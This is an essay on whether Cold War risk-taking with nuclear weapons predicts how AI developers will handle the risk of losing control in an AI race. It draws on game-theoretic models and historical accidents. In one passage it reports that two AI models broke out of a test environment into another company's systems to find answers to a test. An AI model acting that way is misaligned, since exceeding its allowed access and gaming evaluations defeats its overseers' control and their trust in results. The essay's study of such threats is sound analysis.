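# Local accidents and global catastrophe: what Cold War risk-taking says about AI developers

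## The argument from the Cold War to AI

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often turn to the history of nuclear weapons. During the Cold War (about 1947 to 1991), the United States and the Soviet Union built weapons that could kill hundreds of millions of people. Both governments tolerated accidents and false alarms, largely because each feared that the other would get ahead. Some writers infer that the companies and governments now developing advanced AI will take similar chances with civilization. Others conclude from the same history that governments endangered crews, bystanders and sometimes whole regions, but rarely, if ever, knowingly put all of humanity at risk.

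In July 2026, Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to build AI to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. He did so in a comment beside his signature on "Pacing the Frontier", in which employees of rival AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026). A GitHub user kept a copy of the comment (akrolsmir, 2026). Zhao thought that American companies could probably coordinate among themselves, and was more worried about an arms race with China. He wrote that the Manhattan Project "thought they might ignite all of the oxygen in the atmosphere" and went ahead with a test anyway. He feared that countries racing to build AI would likewise take "terribly excessive safety risks", which could lead to the destruction of key infrastructure or the general disempowerment of humanity.

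Critics dispute the physics in this comparison. The physicists feared that the test might set off runaway nuclear fusion of nitrogen in the air, known as atmospheric ignition, and accounts differ on whether calculations had ruled this out beforehand. But Zhao's argument does not depend on this one episode.

### The arms race in brief

The test was Trinity, the first explosion of an atomic bomb, in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945. It came before the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union were still allies, and American officials had feared a German bomb. Germany had surrendered in May, so even that race was over by the time of the test. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three weeks after Trinity and another on Nagasaki three days later.

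The alliance broke down over the next few years. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, earlier than most American analysts had expected, and in January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusing light nuclei and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. The United States exploded its first full-scale device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American politicians began to warn of a "missile gap" in Moscow's favor, though the United States was actually ahead. By the 1960s each side could devastate the other within about an hour, and each kept part of its forces ready for quick launch in case the other struck first.

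So the fear of falling behind was real on both sides even when the facts behind it were wrong.

### Why people call AI development a race

The corresponding fear about AI starts with the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which many researchers expect, meaning systems that do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people. Some expect superintelligence, which would be far more capable still, to follow soon after. If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, a small lead might quickly grow into a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to dominate all rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) traces how this prospect entered American politics. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has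 declared that whoever wins AI wins. Companies also race one another, and experts told Nolan that none can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), described this position as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in game theory in which each player does better by pressing on whatever the others do, although all would do better if all held back.

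The racers might lose control of what they are building. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend and people can no longer stop or correct them. It need not involve malice. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding them for results, and a capable system may earn the reward in ways nobody wanted, or may behave well in training for reasons that stop applying afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control somewhat more widely, as systems coming to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control", whether they undermined that control or people handed it over. Rendall and colleagues think racing makes loss of control more likely, because building AGI without regard for safety is quicker and easier than building it safely, and because a race takes time, money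 and cooperation away from safety research.

### The inference, step by step

Taken apart, the argument has four steps:

1. Cold War actors knew that what they were doing carried a grave risk.
2. They accepted the risk in order to stay ahead of a rival.
3. AI developers face similar incentives.
4. So AI developers will accept a similar risk.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. They suggest that the same reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" of AI when the alternative is to lag behind. They are right to say "could", because each step of the argument can fail.

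It is hard to establish whether officials knowingly took a risk, because they may never have heard of the danger, may have misjudged the odds, or may have heard the warning and not believed it. The case of the Trinity test is still disputed. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races for risky technologies, write that the physicist Edward Teller raised the danger of igniting the atmosphere in the summer of 1942 and that his colleagues stayed worried until the test itself. If so, the test was a gamble, but if calculations had already ruled this out, the physicists had checked first, as anyone would have wanted.

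Even if the actors did know of the risk, their decision to go ahead is weak evidence of their risk tolerance, the highest probability of a given harm that a decision-maker would knowingly accept. Someone who proceeds believing that the chance of disaster is one in a million has shown a tolerance of at least one in a million, but that choice doesn't show whether they would have proceeded at one in ten. The motive is uncertain too. Fear of a German bomb helps explain why the Manhattan Project existed, but it can hardly explain a test held two months after Germany's surrender. Finally, historians can study only the gambles that humanity survived, so the record suffers from survivorship bias, the error that arises when failed cases are missing from the evidence.

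The claim that AI developers face incentives like those of the Cold War assumes a similar race, and Rendall and colleagues doubt there is one. Writing in October 2026, they saw less secrecy and technology control than in the nuclear arms race, and no public sign in China's words or actions that it meant to beat the United States to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying about such a race comes from the American technology industry, which stands to gain from it. But Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may start to race if it believes the United States is racing.

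Even in a real race, the pressure to gamble varies. Stafford and colleagues model two states that compete to be the first to use a new technology. In each period, a state can wait and learn more or go ahead with a version of its choosing. A more capable version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. The state that is behind gambles only when hostility is high and it is close enough to have a chance of winning. For example, they suggest that Britain would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to catch up with a new American weapon, while Russia might. Showing that there is a race is therefore not enough to establish step 3, which also depends on how much the competitors dread each other's victory and how far apart they are. AI companies also differ from Cold War governments because a state can regulate them, though no such authority exists above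 the United States and China.

The conclusion can fail even if everything before it holds, because "a similar risk" may mean a similar probability or a similar harm, and people do not trade these off one for one. A crude sum shows the size of the problem. Let *L* be how bad a developer thinks it would be for the rival to win, *D* how bad the feared disaster would be, and *q* the amount by which cutting corners lowers the rival's chance of winning. Cutting corners brings an expected gain of *qL*, and it costs *pD* if *p* is the added chance of disaster. A developer who reasons this way will go ahead as long as

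*p* < *qL* / *D*.

If *L* is 100 and *q* is one tenth, the gain is 10. The developer will then accept up to a 50 percent risk of an accident with a *D* of 20, which might be a wrecked plant and some deaths, but only up to a 1 percent risk of a catastrophe with a *D* of 1,000. The rivalry is the same in both cases. A long history of tolerating local accidents is therefore compatible with great caution about global catastrophe, and inferring a tolerance for catastrophe from that history would require a further argument.

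"Better dead than Red" supplies such an argument, if anyone in power believed it. It implies that *D* is no greater than *L*. If both are set at 100, the limit rises to 10 percent, the sort of figure that Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind. The slogan alone is poor evidence that leaders weighed the outcomes that way, because they may only have found it useful. Answering that question would take evidence from the historical record.

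### Kinds of risk

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "risk", which covers several things that the Cold War record mixes together.

Local accident risk and civilization-scale risk differ mainly in size. Local accident risk is the chance of harm confined to a crew, a workforce, nearby people or a region, however severe it is there. For example, infectious germs escaped several times from Soviet biological weapons laboratories. Those escapes count as local accidents, although a contagious enough germ could have spread much further. Civilization-scale risk is the chance of an event that kills a large share of humanity, ends civilization or permanently removes human control, with extinction as the extreme case. American and Soviet early-warning systems sometimes signaled a nuclear attack when there was none, and a mistaken retaliation could have begun a nuclear war. Such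 an episode is a near miss, an event that could have led to catastrophe but did not. People often dispute how close it came. Zhao fears one result of each kind. Wrecked infrastructure may be a national disaster, while the disempowerment of humanity is a civilization-scale one by definition.

Harm can also be accidental or deliberate. A war set off by a faulty warning is accidental. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, by contrast, the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war, and a leader could still have decided not to fire. Loss of control over AI looks more like the faulty warning, because it can happen without anyone wanting it. Willingness to threaten war is therefore an imperfect guide to willingness to run an AI system that might escape its developers' control.

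Knowing acceptance of a risk means going ahead after someone has raised the possible harm and the decision-maker has weighed it. President Eisenhower is a fairly clear example. He gave American commanders in Europe authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, so that they could still act if communications broke down. Stafford and colleagues note that he was aware that "something foolish down the chain of command" might set off an unintended war. By contrast, the US government acted in ignorance when it developed cyberweapons that criminals later stole and used against the public, a danger it had not meant to create. In both cases a state took a risk for advantage, but only Eisenhower's decision shows what a leader would knowingly accept.

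It also matters who bears the risk. A test pilot who flies an unproven aircraft mostly endangers himself, and he has agreed to it. Eisenhower's decision endangered the people of Western Europe and everyone else a nuclear war would have reached, and they had no chance to object because he kept it secret. Loss of control over AI would threaten its developers as much as anyone, which gives them a selfish reason to be careful, but nearly all of the people at risk would be outsiders who never agreed to it.

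Finally, building a technology is different from deploying it. A government can keep a warhead in storage behind a code lock or put it on high alert, which makes it more useful in a war and more likely to go off by mistake. The line is less sharp with AI. A developer that delays deployment does not necessarily delay the risk, because a model, unlike a stored warhead, can break out of the environment where it is being tested. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to look for the answers to a test they were taking. Nolan reported that one of them was a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release.

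## The view that Cold War leaders gambled with humanity

On the darkest reading of the Cold War, leaders knowingly gambled with hundreds of millions of lives because losing to the other side seemed worse. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI will tempt governments in the same way. They mention "Better dead than Red" when discussing what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems take over AI research and thousands of copies design their own successors. They think that anyone who starts one at full speed will probably lose control of it, but that states may do so anyway because the winner could gain a lasting monopoly on power. If several governments make this bet, the result is "global Russian roulette". If three governments each ran an independent 10 percent risk of disaster, the world would face a total risk of about 27 percent.

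They acknowledge that the builders of dangerous technology are not always so reckless. By their account, the physicist Arthur Compton would not have accepted more than three chances in a million that the Trinity test would ignite the atmosphere, and they want AI developers to stay near that figure. But Germany had surrendered before the test, and they fear that the pursuit of a monopoly may override such caution when there is an active rival.

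Rendall and colleagues quote the passage and add that, with no authority above the competing states, the least cautious state may decide the outcome for everyone. They cite the Cuban missile crisis as a precedent for extreme risk-taking.

### Kennedy's odds

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy blockaded the island and demanded their removal, and after a tense week the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed.

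Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis "somewhere between one out of three and even". His speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, reported the figure in his book *Kennedy* (1965), published after the president's death. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman 2022) collects estimates from other advisers, who remembered the danger quite differently. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put the risk at one in 100. Douglas Dillon, the Treasury secretary, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange, while Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, feared that he might not live to see another Saturday.

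These men had much the same information, yet Kennedy's and Bundy's figures differ by a factor of 30 or more, so Kennedy's estimate is weak evidence of the real danger. But it is good evidence of the risk he was willing to accept, provided he believed it at the time. Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, warns that participants sometimes had reasons to exaggerate the risk and sometimes to play it down. If Sorensen's figure is right, it is probably the best single piece of evidence for this view, because it is hard to find another leader who put the chance of catastrophe so high and carried on.

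Even so, Kennedy was estimating the odds of war, and a war might have stopped short of an all-out nuclear exchange. He also chose the blockade over the more dangerous air strikes and invasion that some of his advisers wanted. But in Hellman's account, domestic politics, including the coming midterm elections, often shaped the main decisions, and both leaders had taken positions the month before that they could not easily abandon. To that extent, Kennedy accepted the risk of war for something well short of national survival.

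Nobody in Washington accepted the full danger of the Cuban Missile Crisis, because nobody there knew how great it was. Soviet forces in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons ready for use against an invasion, and the Soviet submarines that American destroyers were harassing carried nuclear torpedoes. Taking this into account, Hellman puts the risk of such a crisis growing into full-scale nuclear war above 10 percent. At exactly 10 percent, the chance of getting through ten such crises without one would be about 35 percent.

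### What the war plan would have done

There is better evidence on how bad a nuclear war would have been than on how likely it was. In late 1960 President Eisenhower approved the first Single Integrated Operational Plan, SIOP-62, which combined American nuclear forces in one coordinated attack. In spring 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, a Defense Department consultant who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, drafted a question about how many people the plan would kill in the Soviet Union and China. The White House sent it to the Joint Chiefs of Staff in President Kennedy's name.

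Ellsberg expected that nobody had worked this out and that the Chiefs would have to admit it. *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* (Ellsberg 2009) says they replied within about a week with a graph that started at 275 million deaths and rose to 325 million after six months. He then asked about the rest of the world. The Chiefs predicted another 100 million deaths in Eastern Europe, at least 100 million in neutral neighbors such as Finland, Austria and India, and perhaps 100 million in Western Europe, depending on the wind. Ellsberg puts the total at roughly 600 million, and he told Democracy Now! that the world then had 3 billion people. The total left out deaths from a Soviet counterattack. It also left out deaths from fire, which the planners thought too hard to predict and which Ellsberg believes would have doubled the total.

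Historians have not found the document Ellsberg saw. Burr (2023), a historian at the National Security Archive, compares Ellsberg's total with a 1961 report by the Joint Chiefs that drew its numbers from the war plan. That report estimated 108 million deaths in the Soviet Union, half its population, and 212 million in the Soviet Union and China together. *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (Unredacted, 2011) adds 2.3 million Poles. Ellsberg's total includes deaths from fallout in other countries, but that explains only part of the gap, because his figure for immediate deaths in the Soviet Union and China is already higher than 212 million.

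The larger estimate, a fifth of humanity, is clearly on the civilization scale. The smaller one, about 7 percent, reaches that scale only if we add deaths from Soviet retaliation and the hunger that would have followed, which neither estimate included.

The presidents knew how destructive a nuclear war could be, because a secret committee reported to them each year on how one would go. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) summarizes the committee's work. The war it imagined in 1958 killed 50 million Americans, as well as 196 million people in the Soviet bloc and China within 30 days. Eisenhower thought this level of destruction was about right. He said that there was "a human limit" to the devastation people could endure, and that it would be wrong to go further and pulverize the Soviet Union completely. Kennedy's first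 such briefing, in July 1961, described an attack that killed between 48 and 71 million Americans outright. He told his secretary of state, "And we call ourselves the human race," possibly after this briefing.

The evidence is strong that leaders knew how large a disaster they were risking and accepted it. Officials showed two presidents the estimated death tolls, and both found them appalling but kept the plan in force. Ellsberg holds that every later president has accepted the same risk. But the death tolls are evidence only of what leaders were prepared to threaten, not of how likely they thought it was that anyone would carry out the plan. A president who thought the chance was tiny was taking a different gamble from one who thought it was one in three.

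### Whether leaders thought humanity would survive

American officials mostly expected that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe but that humanity would survive it. Ellsberg recalls that the graph showed him the end of most cities and people in the Northern Hemisphere but not, as far as he knew then, of all humanity. In its 1958 report, the secret committee described both countries as devastated but judged that after the exchange "the balance of strength would be on the side of the United States". The committee did not find until 1963 that neither side would come out ahead, even if the United States struck first.

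In March 1954 Georgy Malenkov, the Soviet premier, said in a public speech that a new world war with modern weapons would mean the end of world civilization. That month Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb program, and several fellow physicists drafted an article for the party leadership warning that about a hundred hydrogen bombs might make life impossible over the whole Earth. The leadership never published it. Khrushchev and others attacked Malenkov's remark, and within weeks he was saying instead that a war would destroy capitalism. It is hard to tell whether his critics disbelieved the physicists or merely thought the message was bad for morale and useful against a rival. Either way, the government had heard a warning of human extinction from the people best placed to give it, and it tested its first full-scale hydrogen bomb the next year.

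The physicists were thinking of radiation, but smoke turned out to be the more serious threat to people far from any target. Ellsberg stresses that no president knew of this for the first two decades after he saw the graph. In 1983 a group that included the astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that soot from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cause a "nuclear winter", with freezing temperatures in summer and the loss of harvests across much of the world. Biologists working from the same results would not rule out human extinction. Other climate modelers soon found a milder cooling, and researchers still disagree. Burr mentions a recent study that projects 5 billion deaths. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the question in 2025 and stressed the uncertainty at each step, from how much of a city would burn to how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere.

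The charge that leaders gambled with humanity therefore depends on the date. Before 1983 an American president could put a large part of humanity at risk without believing that he was risking all of it, but after that, leaders on both sides had at least heard that they might be. The two arsenals grew until about 1986 and then shrank, but both countries kept enough weapons to cause a nuclear winter, if the calculations are right. Ellsberg thinks it almost certain that both still had plans for massive attacks on cities 25 years later.

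### Weapons ready to fire

A long-range missile takes about half an hour to travel between continents, and one from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner. Missiles in fixed silos may not survive the attack. Under launch on warning, a government fires them as soon as its radars and satellites report incoming missiles, before the first warhead lands. This saves the missiles and so discourages an enemy from trying to destroy them. It also leaves leaders only minutes to decide whether the warning is real, and both sides had false alarms. American planners expected the Soviet Union to consider launch on warning, and a map that the National Security Archive released shows the fallout on the United States from an imagined Soviet attack of this kind in mid-1965.

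American plans also allowed for firing earlier than that. According to Ellsberg, the Joint Chiefs thought general war was most likely to begin with an American nuclear strike as a conventional fight over Berlin or Eastern Europe escalated. They thought the next most likely beginning was an American strike to forestall a Soviet attack that seemed imminent, and the least likely was a Soviet surprise attack. In all three cases, the plan called for sending whatever forces were available against the same targets, including the large cities of China, even if China had no part in the quarrel. If the warning of a Soviet attack was wrong, the United States would have started the war itself by striking to forestall it.

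The Soviet Union also built a system to make sure that it could retaliate. Perimeter, which Western writers often call the "dead hand", entered service in the mid-1980s. By most accounts, Soviet leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the high command, a few officers in a deep bunker could send up rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Accounts differ on whether it could have worked without the officers. Rendall and colleagues cite it as a precedent for automating the decision to launch.

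Perimeter sounds like the purest example of gambling with humanity, but I would be a poor one if its designers' reasoning was sound.

A leader who could count on retaliation even if he waited and was killed had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. Guaranteed retaliation may have made an accidental war less likely, while making mutual destruction more certain after a real attack.

### How the danger became permanent

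Matthew Rendall, a political scientist at the University of Nottingham, argues that governments could come to live with the danger of nuclear war without anyone preferring death to defeat. His article *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) treats the atomic bomb as a cautionary tale about how societies adopt an existentially dangerous technology and then get stuck with it. To "macrosecuritise" something is, roughly, to treat it as a threat to all humanity that calls for extraordinary measures.

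Rendall sums up the argument in a forum post, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity. Leading scientists and even many politicians wanted international control of atomic energy, or a world government. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognized the danger, societies had arranged themselves around the weapons and could no longer easily give them up. This is a case of the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can control a technology most easily when it is new, but that is also when they know least about the harm it will do.

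The other half of the argument is that the risk accumulates over time. Nuclear weapons make major war far worse, though many people believe they also make it rarer. Hellman estimates that between the end of the Cold War and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the risk of a major nuclear war was on the order of 1 percent a year. At that rate, the risk is about 4 percent over a four-year presidential term and about 63 percent over a century. Each government enjoys most of the benefits of deterrence during its own term and leaves most of the expected harm to other countries and later generations. The next government faces the same choice, and this repeats until a war happens.

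Rendall doesn't think the public reasons this coldly. In surveys, many Americans and Russians said nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. It seemed to them a distant problem that they could do nothing about. *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall 2022) had already used research on risk perception to explain why governments keep neglecting a disaster that is unlikely in any one year but inevitable in the long run.

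This is a weaker charge than "Better dead than Red", because people who put off a problem have hardly weighed it. But it may be a better basis for prediction, since few leaders are fanatics and nearly all of them put things off. Rendall suggests that people could put off dealing with the risks of AI in the same way, and quotes an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent critics of AI development, in which companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the last, but the top rung kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is.

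Rendall discusses a limit to the comparison between nuclear war and superintelligence. Nuclear war is a "state risk", which builds up for as long as people are exposed to it. Many writers regard superintelligence as a "transition risk", which ends once somebody has built a system that reliably does what people want. Rendall doubts that the risk will end so neatly, because the work may take a long time and a solution may not last.

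### The break-even risk

We can work out how large a risk a government would accept if it reasoned coldly and feared a rival's victory. Suppose it values disaster at 0, its own victory at 1, and the rival's victory at *b*. Let *r* be the chance that its own project ends in disaster, and *s* the chance that the rival's does. Assume for now that the government is sure to beat the rival if it races, and that the rival will go ahead if the government holds back.

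Racing is then worth 1 − *r*. Holding back is worth (1 − *s*)*b*, because the rival avoids disaster with probability 1 − *s* and the government then gets *b*. Racing pays as long as

*r* < 1 − (1 − *s*)*b*.

The table gives the highest risk worth running for several values of *b* and *s*.

| Value of the rival's victory | Rival's risk 0% | Rival's risk 10% | Rival's risk 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as good as one's own) | 0% | 10% | 30% |
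| 0.9 | 10% | 19% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 55% | 65% |
| 0 (as bad as disaster) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

"Better dead than Red", taken literally, puts *b* at 0 or below, which makes any risk short of certain disaster worth running. But a government can accept a risk of 10 percent or more without believing anything like the slogan. If it thinks the rival's victory would be nine tenths as good as its own and the rival would run a 10 percent risk of disaster, the highest risk it will accept is 19 percent. If it thinks the rival's victory would be half as good, the limit is 55 percent. Even a government that doesn't care who wins will accept 10 percent, because the rival would run that same risk if it held back.

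A government would stay within Compton's limit of three in a million only if it were almost perfectly content to see its rival win and almost certain that the rival would build AI safely. Few governments in a serious rivalry would meet either condition. A government could therefore accept the double-digit risk that Hendrycks and colleagues fear without being unusually reckless, as long as it believed the rival would build the AI regardless.

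We can use the same sum to interpret Kennedy's odds. Suppose he thought the blockade carried a one-in-three risk of all-out nuclear war and giving way carried none. His choice then makes sense only if he valued a world with Soviet missiles in Cuba at less than two thirds of a clear success, on a scale where nuclear war is 0. That is a surprisingly low value for a setback that would have left the United States intact. If he privately agreed with Bundy's one in 100, he could have valued that world at almost 0.99 and still chosen the blockade. He may also have feared that giving way would lead to a worse crisis later, perhaps over Berlin, which would raise *s*. We can't tell from the choice alone which of these he believed.

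### Deterrence and the hotline

Most Cold War leaders would have denied that they were gambling, because they thought the threat of nuclear war made war less likely. The Strategic Air Command, which flew the American bombers, had the motto "Peace Is Our Profession". Ellsberg himself did not object to deterrence in 1961, when he was working to make sure the United States could strike back after a surprise attack. If these leaders were right, giving up nuclear weapons would have been the bigger gamble, and we can infer little from their decision to keep them about how much risk they would have taken for an advantage.

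This is a good objection, but it covers only part of what Cold War leaders did. The American threat was meant to deter conventional attacks as well as nuclear ones. The United States promised to start a nuclear war if necessary to keep the Soviet Union from taking West Berlin. That is close to making "Better dead than Red" official policy, though the threat may have been a bluff.

Deterrence also doesn't easily explain what leaders kept secret. Eisenhower secretly gave his commanders launch authority. Stafford and colleagues infer from the secrecy that he wanted to improve the chances of winning a war, since an enemy can't be deterred by an arrangement it has never heard of. Ellsberg found that the admiral in charge of the Pacific had passed the authority further down, to be used if communications failed. At the time, the links between Washington, Hawaii and the western Pacific each failed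 about once a day. Eisenhower also relied on the single inflexible war plan partly because he did not want to pay for forces to fight any other kind of war with the Soviet Union.

Leaders did take steps to reduce the danger. During the Cuban crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the hotline. The United States also shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the code locks that prevent unauthorized use of a warhead. In 1962, as Burr recounts, McNamara advised Kennedy against building a force for a disarming first strike, because the surviving Soviet missiles could still kill roughly 50 million Americans. Kennedy agreed. Nixon, Carter and Reagan all asked for war plans that would kill fewer people, but until the late 1980s planners kept producing options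 that used large numbers of weapons.

These measures are evidence that leaders cared about safety, but they are weaker evidence of how much leaders would give up for it, because most of them required little sacrifice. The hotline helped both sides equally and left neither behind. The code locks made accidents less likely on whichever side installed them. Stronger evidence would be a government giving up an advantage it believed decisive in order to lower the risk of a shared disaster. McNamara's advice comes closest, but he didn't think the Air Force could deliver the advantage he was turning down.

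### Whether a race defeats itself

The break-even calculation makes racing look sensible partly because it leaves out how racing affects the other side. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. The case for a race assumes that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

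If that is true, a rival that sees the project coming has good reason to attack it before it is finished. The leading state can avoid an attack if the rival hasn't noticed what is at stake, but then there is nobody to race. It could try to hide the project, but that would be very hard at the necessary scale. Or the rival may hold off because it expects to win, but then the race is too close for anyone to slow down for safety.

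If the same assumption holds, losing control of the AI system would be more dangerous, because the system could defeat any army. Loss of control would also be more likely. Rivals could keep up or step in if progress were gradual, so a decisive advantage probably requires a very sudden leap in ability, which leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the system. And if the project succeeds, the few people who run it could overpower their own country's democracy, which the race was supposed to protect.

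For these reasons Katzke and Futerman reject the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. They describe a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race only if the other races. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back whenever it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but they show how little trust states would need if racing is as dangerous as Katzke and Futerman believe.

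They admit that a government might still race. In one of their examples, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, and that if it holds back there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it. A government that ranks Chinese dominance as low as human extinction will go ahead, because 10 percent is less than 20. This conclusion depends largely on the ranking. Suppose instead that the government values a world without superintelligence at 1 and a Chinese victory at 0.9, and that a Chinese attempt carries a 10 percent risk of disaster. The break-even risk then falls to about 4 percent, and the United States should hold back.

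Racing may also make the rival less careful. If racing gives the government whose limit was 19 percent only an even chance of winning, and raises the rival's risk of disaster from 10 to 30 percent, that government's limit falls to 1 percent. For a government that values the rival's victory at 0.5, the limit falls only from 55 to 45 percent. So the argument that racing defeats itself should persuade a government that could tolerate losing, but it has much less force with one that couldn't, the kind "Better dead than Red" describes.

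Katzke and Futerman have shown that a well-informed government has strong reasons to avoid the race, but the Cold War gives some reason to doubt that governments will act on them. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. It and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections or on who should disarm first, and both went on building bombs. Katzke and Futerman expect inspection to be easier for superintelligence, because a project to build it would look quite different from civilian uses of AI.

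## The view that most accepted risks were local

Some people who worry about AI doubt that nuclear weapons are the right comparison, because people could lose control of an AI system without anyone deciding to.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher and then a doctoral student at Berkeley, raised the doubt in a short comment on the AI Alignment Forum in August 2019. Apart from military uses, he wrote, the danger from AI is mainly accidents, whereas states build nuclear weapons so that they can use them. Everyone can agree that nuclear accidents are bad, and he asked why they shouldn't agree about AI accidents too. The usual answer is that people will trade safety for capability, but Shah questioned whether they had done so with nuclear weapons. He suggested Chernobyl, the Soviet power reactor that exploded in 1986, as a better comparison. He mentioned the comment again that month in an interview,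 AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019).

Several people on the forum disagreed. One reply was that the comparison depends only on people having raced to build nuclear weapons despite the downsides, so the size of the accident risk hardly matters. Another was that everyone wants to avoid reactor accidents but people disagree about how much to give up to prevent them, and that serious accidents have happened.

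Chernobyl supports the second reply, because general agreement that such an accident would be bad did not prevent it. In 1983, Soviet engineers at another plant saw that lowering the control rods into this type of reactor could briefly raise its power, but their superiors never properly warned the operators at Chernobyl. About 30 people died within a few months of the accident, and later cancers may number in the thousands.

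But Chernobyl also shows why someone might find the Cold War record less alarming than it first looks. The Soviet leaders in Moscow were in no physical danger, and their state survived the disaster, though Mikhail Gorbachev later thought it had hastened the Soviet collapse. The weapons programs had many similarly local accidents, which killed launch crews, soldiers, factory workers and people who lived downwind. If most of the risks that governments accepted for the sake of the arms race were local, they are weak evidence that anyone would accept a similar chance of killing everybody.

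### Soldiers and launch crews

On September 14, 1954, a Soviet bomber dropped a 40-kiloton atomic bomb over a training ground near Totskoye, in the southern Urals, and about 45,000 soldiers then fought a mock battle around the spot. The army wanted to test whether troops could attack through a gap opened by a nuclear weapon. Marshal Georgy Zhukov directed the exercise and watched from a distance. The planners knew that radiation was dangerous, so they emptied the nearest villages, had the bomb explode high enough to limit fallout, and issued gas masks and capes.

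Nobody knows how many of the men later fell ill, because the army swore them to secrecy and published no study of their health. The army held only one more such exercise, in 1956, with far fewer troops. The United States had been sending its own soldiers toward atomic explosions in Nevada since 1951. Both governments clearly accepted the risk knowingly, since the exercises were designed to put soldiers near a nuclear explosion.

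Six years after Totskoye, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, wanted a new intercontinental missile, the R-16, to fly before November 7, the anniversary of the revolution. The missile's propellants were poisonous and caught fire on contact with each other. When technicians at the Baikonur launch site found a leak and electrical faults, the safe course was to drain the tanks, which would have delayed the launch by weeks. Instead, they repaired the missile while it was fully fueled, with far more people around it than the work required, including Nedelin, who sat on a chair about 20 meters away.

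On October 24, 1960, about half an hour before the planned launch, a wrongly set electrical sequencer started the second-stage engine, and its flame burst the full tanks below. At least 74 people died, including Nedelin, and some estimates exceed 100. The government said he had died in a plane crash and did not admit the truth until 1989. It tightened the rules for work on fueled missiles, but the program barely paused, and an R-16 flew the following February. In 1967, similar haste led to the deaths of the Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1 crews in spacecraft with known defects.

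### Castle Bravo

The largest American nuclear explosion took place at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on March 1, 1954. The designers of the device, code-named Bravo, expected it to yield 5 or 6 megatons (million tons of TNT), but it yielded 15. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* traces the error to the fuel, lithium deuteride, in which 40 percent of the lithium was the isotope lithium-6. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers had assumed that the rest, lithium-7, would contribute little. But a fast enough neutron breaks lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron, so the explosion produced far more tritium fuel than they had expected.

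Bravo vaporized some 10 million tons of sand, coral and water, according to the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024). The Nuclear Museum puts the fallout area at 7,000 square miles. Over the next three days the American task force evacuated more than 230 people, including 28 of its own servicemen, from three atolls. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, count about 665 islanders who received too much radiation. That is more than the number evacuated, mostly because the task force left about 400 people on another atoll, Ailuk, where it judged the dose tolerable. The fallout also sickened the 23 men of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, one of whom died that September. The task force had limited its own personnel to 3.9 roentgens of radiation exposure in any 13 weeks, but the Defense Threat Reduction Agency records that some of them received considerably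 more.

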